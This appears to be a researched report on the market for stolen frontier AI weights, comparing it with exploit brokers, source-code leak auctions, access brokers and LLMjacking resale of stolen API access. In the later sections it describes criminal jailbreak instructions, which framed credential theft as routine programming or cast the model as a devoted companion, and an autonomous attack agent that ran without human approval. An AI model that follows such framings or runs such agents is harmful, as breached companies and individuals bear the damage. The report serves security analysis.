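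Google says it is unclear how the kit changed hands, but that its spread suggests an active second-hand market. Resale is the most natural explanation, though an employee might have leaked the kit or a hacker might have stolen it. Each group is less likely to have copied it from its predecessor's websites, because a visiting phone received only the exploits that matched its version. There is no public record of any price.

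### How weights compare

The strongest reason to expect a high price for weights is that the buyer can use them in secret. An attacker has to send an exploit to someone else's device, where a security company may catch it, as Google caught Coruna. The buyer of stolen weights can keep them on private machines, and only the model's output may attract attention, for instance if the buyer uses it to break into companies.

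Sharing also reduces the value of weights less than the value of an exploit. When a second customer uses an exploit, the first is more likely to lose it, but a second copy of the weights does not make the first work any worse. Someone who only wants a model that writes code or phishing messages therefore has little reason to pay for exclusivity. The seller would lose most of the premium that exploit buyers pay for it, but could sell more copies, probably at falling prices if the buyers resold them. Exclusivity would still matter to buyers who want a lead over competitors. It would also matter to those who want the model to find zero-day flaws, because two people searching the same software with the same model will tend to find the same flaws, and the model's developer may find them too.

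Stolen weights would lose value more gradually than exploits, but probably sooner. A patch can make an exploit useless against updated devices overnight, whereas a model keeps all its abilities and loses value only as newer models catch up. Its lead over free models would probably last less than a year, which is short compared with the lifespans of the exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied, so the thief would need to sell quickly. Williams could also charge for updates because he still worked at Trenchant. The equivalent for weights would be the developer's next model, which only a thief who still had access could deliver.

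The size of a model's file makes theft easier to notice but matters less to a sale. One of the programs that the Coruna attackers loaded onto victims' phones takes up about a quarter of a megabyte. A trillion-weight model takes up about two terabytes, roughly eight million times as much. Copying it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes nearly two days, which is inconvenient for a buyer but little reason to pay much less.

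A buyer can judge the quality of a stolen model more easily than that of an exploit. D'Antoine notes that customers generally can't inspect an exploit before they pay, and each exploit is different. Anyone can look up how well a well-known AI model performs, or try it through the developer's service. But a seller who shows a buyer impressive answers may be passing the questions on to that service. The buyer can only be sure the weights are real by running them, which requires the seller to hand them over first.

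The cost of running a frontier model weighs heavily against a high price for stolen weights. An exploit can run from an ordinary web server, but a frontier model needs accelerators, and a rational buyer would subtract their cost from any offer for the weights. The difference is smaller for governments, because an intelligence service also needs staff and equipment to turn an exploit into useful information, and Ellis says these can cost tens of millions of dollars to maintain. Criminals who just want to empty wallets don't have those costs, so the difference would be largest for them.

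Weights also have cheaper substitutes. An exploit may be the only good way into a particular locked phone, but most people who want a frontier model can pay the developer for access, buy stolen access at a discount, or download a free model that is nearly as good. XBOW built its Chrome chain with a model that anyone could use. Weights would be most like a valuable exploit if the developer had restricted the model because of its hacking ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because customers couldn't legally get the same thing at any price.

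Weights also have no established semi-legal brokers. A researcher who discovers a flaw can lawfully sell it in many countries, so brokers like Crowdfense can advertise openly and governments can buy from them without admitting to any theft. Thieves can sell stolen exploits through the same brokers, because a stolen exploit looks just like one the seller found. Nobody selling a frontier model's stolen weights could claim to have produced them independently, since only the developer could have made them. None of the published offers above mentions weights.

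A seller without a trusted broker may get very little even for excellent goods. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency and attracted bids of only about two bitcoins, then worth little more than $1,000. Operation Zero's dealings with Williams suggest that some brokers would not mind that weights were stolen, particularly if a government had asked for them. Such a broker already has customers, written contracts and a way to pay in cryptocurrency, and would mainly need someone able to test a model.

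## What happens when stolen source code and company files are put up for sale?

Peter Williams had a broker with paying customers. Most people who steal source code have no such contact, so they advertise it on a forum or a leak site. Some have asked for millions of dollars, but probably none of them got it. The only evidence for the few reported sales is the sellers' own claims.

### GitHub's internal code

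In May 2026 TeamPCP, the group named on the Mistral listing, stole internal code from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code. According to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026), a GitHub employee installed a tampered add-on for a popular code editor, which collected access tokens from the employee's machine. The thieves used these tokens to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories. GitHub noticed on 19 May and replaced its most important keys the same day. It also said the thieves' count broadly matched its own findings. Buyers therefore had better reason to trust this offer than the one for Mistral's code, which Mistral played down.

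TeamPCP asked for at least $50,000 on a criminal forum and posted samples as proof, according to TechRadar's *GitHub confirms breach*. The Hacker News quoted the terms as "1 buyer and we shred the data on our end", with a free release if nobody bought. Lapsus$, an extortion group known for break-ins at Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung, soon joined the sale, and the price rose to $95,000. CPO Magazine's *GitHub Hacker Claims Security Breach Involved About 4,000 Internal Repositories* reports that the price rose when the sale moved from the forum to Lapsus$'s own website.

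The sellers may have raised the price to match a bid. Yalon reports in *TeamPCP Interview Transcript* that the group said its highest offer so far was $95,000. But the group may have passed off its own asking price as an offer to make the code look wanted.

On 13 June Lapsus$ listed the same repositories on its leak site for the highest private bidder, and again threatened to release them to everyone if no buyer came. A real bid of nearly twice the minimum price should already have ended the sale. Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included* supposes that the thieves had spent the weeks since the break-in sorting and valuing the code. But they had already named two prices in May, so it seems more likely that nobody had paid. By late July Lapsus$ had replaced its list of victims with a farewell message, and no sale or free release is publicly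 known.

Even at $95,000, the sellers wanted only about $25 per repository, less than half the roughly $56 the Mistral sellers had asked. The GitHub archive reportedly included the code behind Copilot, GitHub's AI programming assistant, and CodeQL, a tool that searches programs for security flaws. Daily Security Review points out that an attacker could study CodeQL to learn which flaws it misses. That knowledge would have some value to a patient buyer, but the sellers do not seem to have worked out how much.

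### Why the thieves preferred a sale to a ransom

Yalon interviewed a TeamPCP member called T, who said he spoke only for himself. T told Yalon that the group did not practice extortion and wanted money as quickly as possible. It had started out locking victims' files for ransom, but gave that up because stealing and selling paid the same and took much less time. He also said that working with other groups made it easier to sell information fast.

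T added that GitHub could have kept its code private by offering as much as anyone else. The threat of a free release put more pressure on GitHub than on any other bidder, because an outsider who only wanted to read the code could wait for the sale to fail and download it for free. GitHub had as much reason to pay as it would have had after a ransom demand, though the group could truthfully say it had not sent one.

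TeamPCP could sell cheaply because it had other income. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) cites an estimate that one of the group's attacks in March had collected keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. A group with that many keys to use or sell can treat source code as a by-product. A gang that had spent months breaking into one AI developer would probably hold out for more. T also told Yalon that it would soon be time to stop because of the risks, which is another reason to take a small sum early. According to Krebs, one of the two men Australian police arrested in August was a self-described spokesman for the group who went by T, apparently the same person.

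Krebs also found that members of TeamPCP shared a private chat server with whoever runs FulcrumSec, the group that stole Novo Nordisk's models, and with a broker who sells data taken from carmakers. The Mistral, GitHub and Novo Nordisk cases are therefore not three independent tests of the market. The people behind them could share information about prices and customers, and may have made the same mistakes. But a thief might also find a private buyer in a chat room like this without advertising.

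### Sellers who asked for millions

CD Projekt Red, the Polish company that makes the *Witcher* games and *Cyberpunk 2077*, refused to pay a ransomware gang in February 2021. The thieves then auctioned the source code of its games on a Russian-language forum. Bidding started at $1 million and rose in steps of $500,000, and anyone could end the auction by paying $7 million. The Israeli security firm KELA reported that the thieves soon closed the auction, announcing that they had accepted an offer from outside the forum on condition that they sold to nobody else.

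The sale of CD Projekt's data is the best-known sale of stolen source code, but nobody has identified the buyer or the price. Some security analysts suspected that the thieves had attracted no bids and invented a buyer to save face. In June 2021, about four months after the reported sale, CD Projekt said that data from the theft was circulating online, so any buyer had lost the exclusivity they paid for.

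In June 2021, thieves advertised 780 gigabytes of data stolen from Electronic Arts, the American maker of the *FIFA* football games, for $28 million. The data included the code of *FIFA 21* and of the engine that runs many of the company's games. The thieves had bought a stolen login cookie for $10, used it to enter the company's internal chat, and persuaded its technical support staff to let them into the network. No buyer came forward, so they tried to extort the company. When that failed too, they published the whole archive in late July. Other criminals had little use for it because they mostly want personal and financial data.

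In 2026 someone offered to sell access keys, source code and a database from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, for $2 million. However, TechRadar's *'We've identified a security incident'* describes the same sum as a payment for deleting the files and not leaking them. The seller posted 580 employee records as a sample and claimed to belong to ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group, which distanced itself from the affair. Vercel confirmed the break-in, said the exposed customer data was not sensitive, and advised affected customers to replace their keys at once. Criminals probably wanted the keys most, so this advice reduced the package's value within days. No payment is publicly known.

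### The Grand Theft Auto VI leaks

One thief made money from a stolen product without finding a buyer for it. In August 2026, a leaker called CyberLeek posted footage from *Grand Theft Auto VI* about a week before the game's publisher planned to show it. CyberLeek claimed to be protesting against the decision not to sell the game on disc. But *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the leaker also launched a memecoin (a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble), put a link to it on the videos, and offered to sell advertising space on future leaks. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Kapko that this income grows with the size of the audience.

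By the end of August the leaker had withdrawn about $268,000 in fees from trading in the coin, according to a forum user who traced the transactions (Koepp, 2026, *GTA 6 Leaks May Finally Be Over Following $250K Cash-Out*). That is more than the GitHub sellers ever asked for, but less than 0.01% of the $3.3 billion that the game would earn by the end of its launch week, by the lowest estimate Kapko cites.

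CyberLeek then tried to sell the game itself to the public. In October the leaker threatened to release a complete copy unless the publisher, Take-Two, apologised and issued discs, and also set a $30 million target for the coin's total value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cyberleek threatens full GTA 6 build leak unless Take-Two apologizes*. The coin crashed and the leaker announced a retreat, but returned on 19 November, the day the game went on sale, and put nearly the whole Xbox version on a file-sharing network. *GTA 6 Leaker Drops Full Xbox Build Minus One File* (Velasco, 2026) reports that the missing file was the main executable, which the game needs to start. The leaker promised to release it on 23 November, or sooner if the coin's total value reached $15 million.

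Holding back one essential file let people check that the rest was real without being able to use it. A thief with model weights could do the same by withholding some of the files. The scheme also doesn't require a buyer and seller to trust each other, because speculators pay for the coin and may never want the stolen files. But it depends on publicity, so it suits a thief who doesn't mind the victim knowing about the theft. In this case it also ended in a free release. GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 PC version is close, modders say after Cyberleek releases executable* reported that the last file had been released.

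### How leak sites and their auctions work

Ransomware gangs used to make money only by locking a victim's files and selling the key. From late 2019, many also began copying the files first. These gangs give the victim a private chat page to negotiate on. If talks stall, they name the victim on a public leak site, usually with a few documents as proof and a countdown. When the countdown ends, they publish the files, sometimes in stages to give the victim more chances to pay. Some gangs, such as FulcrumSec, now steal files without locking them.

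In June 2020 the gang REvil began auctioning stolen data. Its first lot was data from a Canadian agricultural company, with a starting price of $50,000 and a $5,000 deposit from each bidder. It later offered files on several celebrity clients of a New York law firm, starting at $600,000 for each client's files. No winning bid is publicly known, though the auctions may have frightened some victims into paying.

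Another gang, Rhysida, has held auctions more regularly. It broke into the British Library in October 2023 and the next month offered the stolen files to a single buyer for 20 bitcoins, then worth roughly £600,000. The library did not pay. After a week Rhysida published about 600 gigabytes, which it said was 90% of the total. Somebody may have bought the rest, but nobody has confirmed it. In December 2023 Rhysida asked for 50 bitcoins, about $2 million, for files from the game developer Insomniac Games, and then published 98% of them. The following year it marked data from a Chicago children's hospital as sold, after asking for about $3.4 million. Only the gang has claimed that this sale happened, although fraudsters can at least use children's medical and personal records.

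| Case | Asking price | Outside buyer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD Projekt Red, 2021 | $1 million starting bid, $7 million to end the auction | One, on the sellers' word alone | Stolen data circulating online by June 2021 |
| Electronic Arts, 2021 | $28 million | None known | Published free after about seven weeks |
| British Library, 2023 | 20 bitcoins (about £600,000) | None confirmed | 90% published |
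| Insomniac Games, 2023 | 50 bitcoins (about $2 million) | None confirmed | 98% published |
| Vercel, 2026 | $2 million | None known | Unknown |
| GitHub, 2026 | $50,000, then $95,000 | One offer of $95,000, on the sellers' word alone | Still on sale in June; no known sale or release |
| *Grand Theft Auto VI*, 2026 | None; targets of $30 million and then $15 million for the value of a coin | None; coin traders paid about $268,000 in fees | Published free |

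No systematic study appears to have measured how often outsiders buy data from leak sites. Such a study would be hard because private buyers don't disclose their purchases and gangs can label data as sold when it wasn't. Researchers would also have trouble telling a sale to an outsider from a late payment by the victim, since the files go unpublished in both cases.

The share of victims who pay is better known. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims, found that 85% of its cases ended in payment in early 2019. In the third quarter of 2025 the share was 23%, the lowest it had recorded up to then. In that quarter, 19% of cases ended in payment when the criminals had stolen data without locking anything. These cases are more comparable to the theft of weights, because a developer still has its own copy afterward. Coveware's clients are not a random sample, and victims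 who hire a negotiator may be more inclined to pay.

Victims have learned that paying a ransom gets them little. When police took over the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024, they found data that victims had paid to have deleted. As more victims refuse to pay, gangs have a stronger reason to look for other buyers. But most of the auctions described here followed a victim's refusal, and none of those produced a confirmed sale.

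### Why the files sell badly

A competitor might gain the most from a victim's stolen code, but the risk of being caught with it is usually too great. The victim could sue, prosecutors could bring charges, and any employee who learned where the code came from could report it. In 2006, a Coca-Cola employee and two accomplices offered company secrets to Pepsi. Pepsi told Coca-Cola, and the FBI caught the three people. Even Wine, a volunteer project that lets Windows programs run on other operating systems, turns away contributors who have seen Microsoft's private source code.

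Code also loses much of its value away from the company that wrote it. CrowdSec (2026), a French security firm, learned in September that someone had leaked its private repositories in May. It said the code had value but couldn't really harm the company, because its service depends on having a large network of users, which a thief can't copy. Most of the leaked code had also changed considerably by September. CrowdSec's argument is sound, although the company naturally wants to reassure its customers. Similarly, someone who bought GitHub's code would not get GitHub's users or the engineers who understand the code.

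The victim is therefore the likeliest buyer, and it would be paying to keep the files from being published. How much that is worth varies widely with what was stolen. The release of embarrassing emails or patient records can lead to lawsuits and drive away customers, while the release of source code may do little harm if rivals are afraid to use it. Electronic Arts evidently decided that it could tolerate the release of its code.

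A buyer also can't count on getting the only copy. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 the group Lapsus$ said it had stolen as much as four terabytes of data, including source code, from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models. In July, in a farewell message that replaced its list of victims, Lapsus$ wrote that it had already sold all the data to Chinese companies. Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026) reports that the group then offered the same data to one more buyer for $150,000. The first sale may never have happened, but if it did, the Chinese companies learned from a public notice that Lapsus$ had kept a copy and was trying to sell it again.

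Threatening to release the files for free may frighten the victim, but it also makes the files harder to sell to anyone else, because their price will probably fall to zero. Outsiders then have a reason to pay only if they need the files immediately or want to keep them from others, and they have no assurance that paying will keep the files from others.

The asking price seems to have made little difference. Prices have ranged from $25,000 for Mistral's code to $28 million for Electronic Arts' code, and the cheap offers have sold no more often than the expensive ones. If many companies had wanted the files but found them too expensive, the cheap offers should have sold.

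### Would weights sell any better?

Stolen weights would be much easier for a buyer to use than stolen source code, because they are the finished model. Someone with suitable machines could have it running within days. A buyer of a game's code needs a studio to turn it into something people will pay for, and a buyer of Mistral's training code needs data and a great deal of computing power to produce a model.

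Using a stolen model privately also hides the purchase better than selling a game built on stolen code, though the company's staff would know, and the firm that rents it machines might too. Most lawful companies would be taking a serious legal risk just to save on the developer's fees. The exceptions are companies that the developer refuses to serve and those that want to study or retrain the weights to build their own model.

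*Grand Theft Auto VI* was also a finished product, and it still found no outside buyer. Each player would gain only about the price of a game, so the leaker could charge many people a little but had no single buyer to charge a lot. A frontier model has fewer possible users, and some of them would gain far more from it, which should make a private sale easier. But the stolen game, like stolen weights, was hard to run. Gamereactor's *Cyberleek's leaked GTA 6 build runs into a wall* (2026) points out that no program could emulate the newest Xbox on a home computer. Hobbyists started on the problem at once, and within a day of the leak a project to convert the Xbox version for PCs had appeared on GitHub. Frontier weights need scarce and expensive chips, which volunteers can't supply by writing code.

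Take-Two sent GitHub a copyright notice that got the unofficial PC port of GTA 6 and its copies, 3,007 repositories in all, removed three days after the port appeared, according to Output Lag's *GTA 6's unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026). An AI developer could send the same kind of notice, but it would face the same limits Meta did when LLaMA leaked.

Stolen code goes out of date when its owner rewrites its systems, as CrowdSec did, but a stolen model would keep working as before. Still, the Electronic Arts thieves spent about seven weeks failing to sell what they had stolen, and GitHub's code was on the market for more than three weeks. Delays like these would use up a noticeable part of a frontier model's short lead over free models.

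The other problems with selling stolen code apply almost fully to stolen weights. The seller could keep a copy, and a threat to release the weights would give outsiders the same reason to wait for a free copy. The developer would probably care more about the loss than CrowdSec did about its code, since the weights are most of what its customers pay to use. It might therefore be a better target for extortion than Electronic Arts was, but that would not produce outside buyers. To find them, a thief would do better to approach a few people who already had the machines to run the model than to post on a forum. GitHub's code drew no confirmed buyer on a forum, even though it was certainly real and was priced at less than many programmers earn in a year.

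## Why do criminals trade access, and what does stolen AI access cost?

No one is confirmed to have bought GitHub's internal code at $50,000, but criminals regularly buy access to company networks from strangers. A similar trade in access to AI models has grown quickly since 2024. Its prices show what criminals will pay to use a frontier model, and anyone trying to sell a model's weights would have to compete with this trade.

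### How access brokers sell

Many of an access broker's customers are ransomware gangs. According to Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report* (2025), a typical advertisement states the victim's country, industry and annual revenue, the type of access, and how much a buyer could do with it. Many sellers add the number of computers on the network and the antivirus software that protects them. They leave out the victim's name because the company might otherwise learn of the break-in before anyone has paid. One listing offered remote desktop access to an American company, with the rights of an ordinary employee, for $1,200. Remote desktop software lets staff control an office computer from elsewhere.

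Buyers probably look first at the victim company's revenue, since a larger company can pay a larger ransom. Brokers usually take the figure from business directories, so it may be wrong. The level of access also matters, because an administrator's account can control every computer on the network, while an intruder with an ordinary employee's account still has to gain further access.

Cyberint, owned by the security company Check Point, collected access listings from four forums over about two and a half years. Most were priced between $500 and $3,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports similar results from Rapid7, another security firm, which studied three forums in the second half of 2024. There, 39% of the offers were priced between $500 and $1,000.

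Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) repeated the study for the second half of 2025, using 530 threads on five forums. The average asking price rose from $2,726 to $113,275. Much of the rise comes from DarkForums, which Rapid7 had not covered before and where asking prices were far higher than on the other forums. DarkForums is fairly easy to join, so some of its sellers may be making false claims. On RAMP, an invitation-only forum with almost as many threads, the average was about $6,400. Prices rose sixfold on one of the older forums and halved on another. A few thousand dollars is therefore still a better estimate of what ordinary access costs than the overall average.

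Both firms counted advertisements and could not see how many led to a sale, but the brokers' behavior suggests they have customers. Two accounts posted nearly four-fifths of RAMP's threads, or about 160 in six months, which they would be unlikely to do if nobody was buying. According to Cyberint, some highly trusted brokers don't describe particular victims and just invite buyers to write to them. Others appear to work directly for ransomware gangs and have no need to advertise.

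Access sells readily because the buyer already knows how to make money from it. A ransomware gang has extorted victims many times, and it doesn't have to find a company willing to use stolen code. Buying from a broker also saves the gang weeks of scouting and breaking in, according to the security firm ZeroFox. At $1,200 a purchase, the gang can afford several bad purchases for each good one, so a seller needs only a modest reputation. Someone paying $1 million for a game's source code has to be much more careful.

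Brokers have several reasons to accept a low price. The access stops working once the victim changes a password or notices the intruder, and the broker can't predict when that will happen. The broker also can't sell the same access to many buyers, because two gangs in the same network would get in each other's way. Brokers might make far more by demanding the ransom themselves, but that takes longer and carries more risk.

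Stolen weights have few of these qualities. They last much longer than a password, and the thief can sell any number of copies. But no buyer has an established way to make money from them, and a buyer would lose a lot if an expensive file turned out to be fake.

### How stolen AI access reaches customers

In 2024, the security company Sysdig discovered LLMjacking, the use or resale of stolen AI access. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that some thieves only wanted free use of the models. Others sold access to people banned by AI companies or to customers in countries under sanctions.

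Many thieves take API keys or session tokens. An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request so the AI company knows whom to charge. A browser stores a session token after someone logs in, and a thief who copies it can use the account without a password or security code. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* notes that many sellers openly advertise stolen tokens.

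Okta, which makes login software, also examined a seven-gigabyte collection of stolen data posted on the messaging service Telegram. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included thousands of tokens that still worked and several dozen API keys, according to Chavanne (2026), in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*. The collection suggests that stolen credentials are plentiful, but it doesn't show how many AI accounts the thieves could use, because many of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts.

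Some sellers don't need to steal keys. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that Poison Claude's advertisements give a $100 bonus on Amazon's cloud service as an example of the free credits it uses. The security firm Intezer notes that most large providers of AI access have free tiers that require only an email address, which can be disposable.

By autumn 2026, the thieves had begun to divide the work, as ransomware gangs and access brokers do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated. Some groups break into companies and take over their AI access. Others run services that Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool this access and sell it to subscribers.

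*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one of these services, Jet Night, sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night can make a profit at this price only by using stolen keys. One thief who supplied it made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much.

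Thieves can steal AI access even from companies that don't use AI. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of Google's cases, the intruders switched on AI services that the victim had never activated. One intruder kept creating and deleting accounts in the victim's cloud while watching the billing page to track the cost of the theft.

Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google as saying that charges from stolen AI access passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents. Okta mentions a $25,000 bill for one software architect and $600,000 in credits lost by an organisation that tests AI. Companies call in Mandiant, which Google owns, for serious incidents, so Google's cases are probably worse than most. Google expects criminals to start preferring LLMjacking to secretly mining cryptocurrency on other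 people's computers, which earns money much more slowly.

### What the customers pay

Google's researchers found dark-web sellers offering access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at up to 97% off, the largest known discounts. The *Financial Times* reported the finding on 26 September 2026, and IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) summarises its report. At 97% off, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers also replace a customer's account for free if the AI company bans it.

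Other studies found smaller discounts. Techzine reported that the marketplace silver.inc offered discounts of 40–60%. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by the security firm Bitsight, which followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. A reseller called CloseRouter charged $0.053 per million input tokens for the Chinese model GLM, compared with the official price of $1.12.

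| Seller | What it offers | Discount on the official price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| silver.inc | Access to AI models | 40–60% | Techzine |
| Jet Night | "Unlimited" use for about $60 a month | 40–76% | Markovic |
| Various services in Okta's study | Access to AI models | 70–90% in some cases | Chavanne |
| CloseRouter | GLM | About 95% | Pogorelec |
| Unnamed dark-web sellers | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Up to 97% | IT之家 |

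Customers may not always get the model they pay for. Rapid7 says that some criminal AI services are little more than public models with a new name and a higher price, and that many don't last long. Part of the discount may so compensate buyers for the risk of being cheated. But sellers can charge very low prices anyway, because someone else pays for the computing.

CloseRouter advertises paid access to GLM, an open-weight model. Since the weights are free, any customers it has for GLM must be paying for the computing and the convenience. Some of them may not be criminals, but a seller of stolen weights still can't assume that everyone who wants to use a model wants to run it themselves.

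### Hacking tools that run on stolen models

Some criminals now sell tools that run on stolen access. Bitsight found a seller on a restricted forum offering MONST3R-AI, a program that searches for security weaknesses on its own. The buyer pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. The seller claims the tool produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this. The seller doesn't host a model, so each customer has to find keys, and Bitsight expects a trade in keys just for such tools.

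Symantec found another tool in the summer of 2026 by setting up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attackers sent the decoy their agent's complete instructions, thinking a real model would carry them out. The agent was supposed to find new targets, break into them, steal data and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people looking for exposed models or testing stolen keys.

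Neither tool needs a private copy of a frontier model. That weakens the case for using stolen weights for hacking, at least for attackers who can tolerate an occasional refusal or a cancelled key. The security firm ReliaQuest found users on a Russian-language forum discussing why nobody had built a truly capable "AI hacker". One reason they gave was that it would take more money and resources than most criminals have. Stolen weights would save a criminal the cost of training such a model, but not the cost of running it.

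### Access or weights?

Access is the better purchase for most criminals. A customer of Jet Night pays about $720 a year and can start at once. Someone with a stolen key uses the developer's machines, whereas a buyer of weights has to find accelerators and people who can set up the model. Resellers can also offer newer models as they come out, while stolen weights don't include the developer's later improvements. Poison Claude, for example, advertised three successive versions of Claude Opus.

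Developers watch for misuse. Anthropic's latest quarterly report found people in more than twenty countries trying to use Claude maliciously, according to 龙 in *黑客盯上AI“金矿*. Okta reports that some AI companies log affected users out and remove their payment cards when they notice a theft. Jet Night has announced several outages on Telegram, probably because victims had cancelled their keys. But bans are a small deterrent to someone who can get another account for a few dollars. Intezer adds that the developer can't trace the customer, because the payments lead only to the reseller.

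The model's refusals are more of a nuisance. The attackers Symantec observed wrote a long set of instructions to get around them. One part described reading passwords and keys as ordinary programming work. Another told the model to play a companion devoted to its user, for whom any refusal would be a betrayal. These tricks, called jailbreaks, were the most discussed AI topic on the forums Bitsight followed, and discussion of them grew by about three-quarters during the study. Evidently many criminals would like a strong model that never refuses. A holder of stolen weights could retrain the model until it stopped refusing, but an open-weight model with its safeguards already removed is free.

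Privacy is the strongest reason for a criminal to buy weights rather than access. The developer can read what a customer of stolen access sends, and so can other people. Poison Claude's operator sees every prompt, according to The Hacker News, and Okta's researchers watched nearly 900 of the service's active users through an interface the operator had misconfigured. Attackers who use a stranger's unprotected server take a similar risk, and some sent their instructions to a decoy run by Symantec. A breach at WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, also exposed the emails and payment data of about 19,000 users. Running the weights on a private machine would hide prompts from all of these people, but a criminal writing phishing messages has little reason to pay much for that.

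### Reaching Mythos without its weights

Fortune reported that the users who got into Mythos with a contractor's credentials in April 2026 found the model by guessing where it was located. The magazine said in its headline that they had "leaked" Mythos, which is misleading if they only used it. Anthropic still had the weights and could shut the users out.

Their methods were simple compared with copying terabytes out of a guarded network. So even when a developer refuses to sell a model to the public, outsiders may find it easier to gain access to the model than to steal its weights. Reselling that access would be harder. Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations, so a reseller who sent hundreds of strangers' requests through one of their accounts would be conspicuous. Jet Night's suppliers, by contrast, can hide among a very large number of ordinary customers. No sale of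 access to Mythos is publicly known.

### Whom stolen access fails

Intelligence services have the most to lose from monitoring. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese government had used its Claude coding tool to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The Information reports that Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the targets. The group could probably replace the accounts easily, but the alerts gave its victims a chance to remove it from their systems. Running a private copy of the model would have avoided both the bans and the alerts. The group still chose a hosted model for a serious operation, so even intelligence services sometimes accept the risk of being monitored.

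Stolen access is also not enough for anyone who wants to change a model or study how it works. A key only lets its user send requests and receive answers, so most of what a competitor could learn from the weights stays on the developer's machines. Someone who wants a restricted model may find no access for sale, or only an account that the developer is watching closely.

The more someone uses a key, the sooner it tends to stop working. A few requests a day may go unnoticed for months, but the key's owner will notice a bill of nearly $1 million. Software can switch to another key when one stops working, so losing a key is only an inconvenience to someone scanning the internet for weak passwords. It would matter more to an organisation that wanted to run thousands of agents continuously for months.

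Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, but *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally supply Chinese customers. A Chinese company that only wants to use an American model can therefore often do so without buying stolen weights, so being barred from buying the model gives it less reason to want them.

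The resellers might want to buy stolen weights, since they already have subscribers and lose business whenever a victim cancels a key. With its own copy of a model, Jet Night would no longer depend on stolen keys. But it would have to pay for the computing that its victims pay for now, unless it ran the copy on hijacked servers, as some groups already do with their own models.

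## Who would want to buy stolen weights?

Anyone who wants to use a frontier model can open an account with the developer or buy stolen access for a few dollars a month. A buyer of weights must want something more, such as privacy, the ability to retrain the model, or a model that the developer doesn't offer to the public. Possible buyers include states that are behind in AI, rival AI companies, operators who rent models to criminals, ransomware and fraud groups, and individuals. Their budgets differ enormously, and a free open-weight model would serve most of them nearly as well.

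### How far behind are the free models?

The better the free models are, the less stolen weights are worth. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December, using scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. He looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached an open-weight model's score. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

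This gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it shrinks at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. A thief who is still looking for a buyer when such a model comes out could have to accept a much lower price.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January on its own index of general ability. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar figure, 4.4 months, from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

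Open-weight models are further behind at hacking, which matters more to many of the buyers considered here. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on short exercises, GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

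| What the testers compared | Gap | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | About 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | About 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | Mid-2026 | AISI |
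| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |

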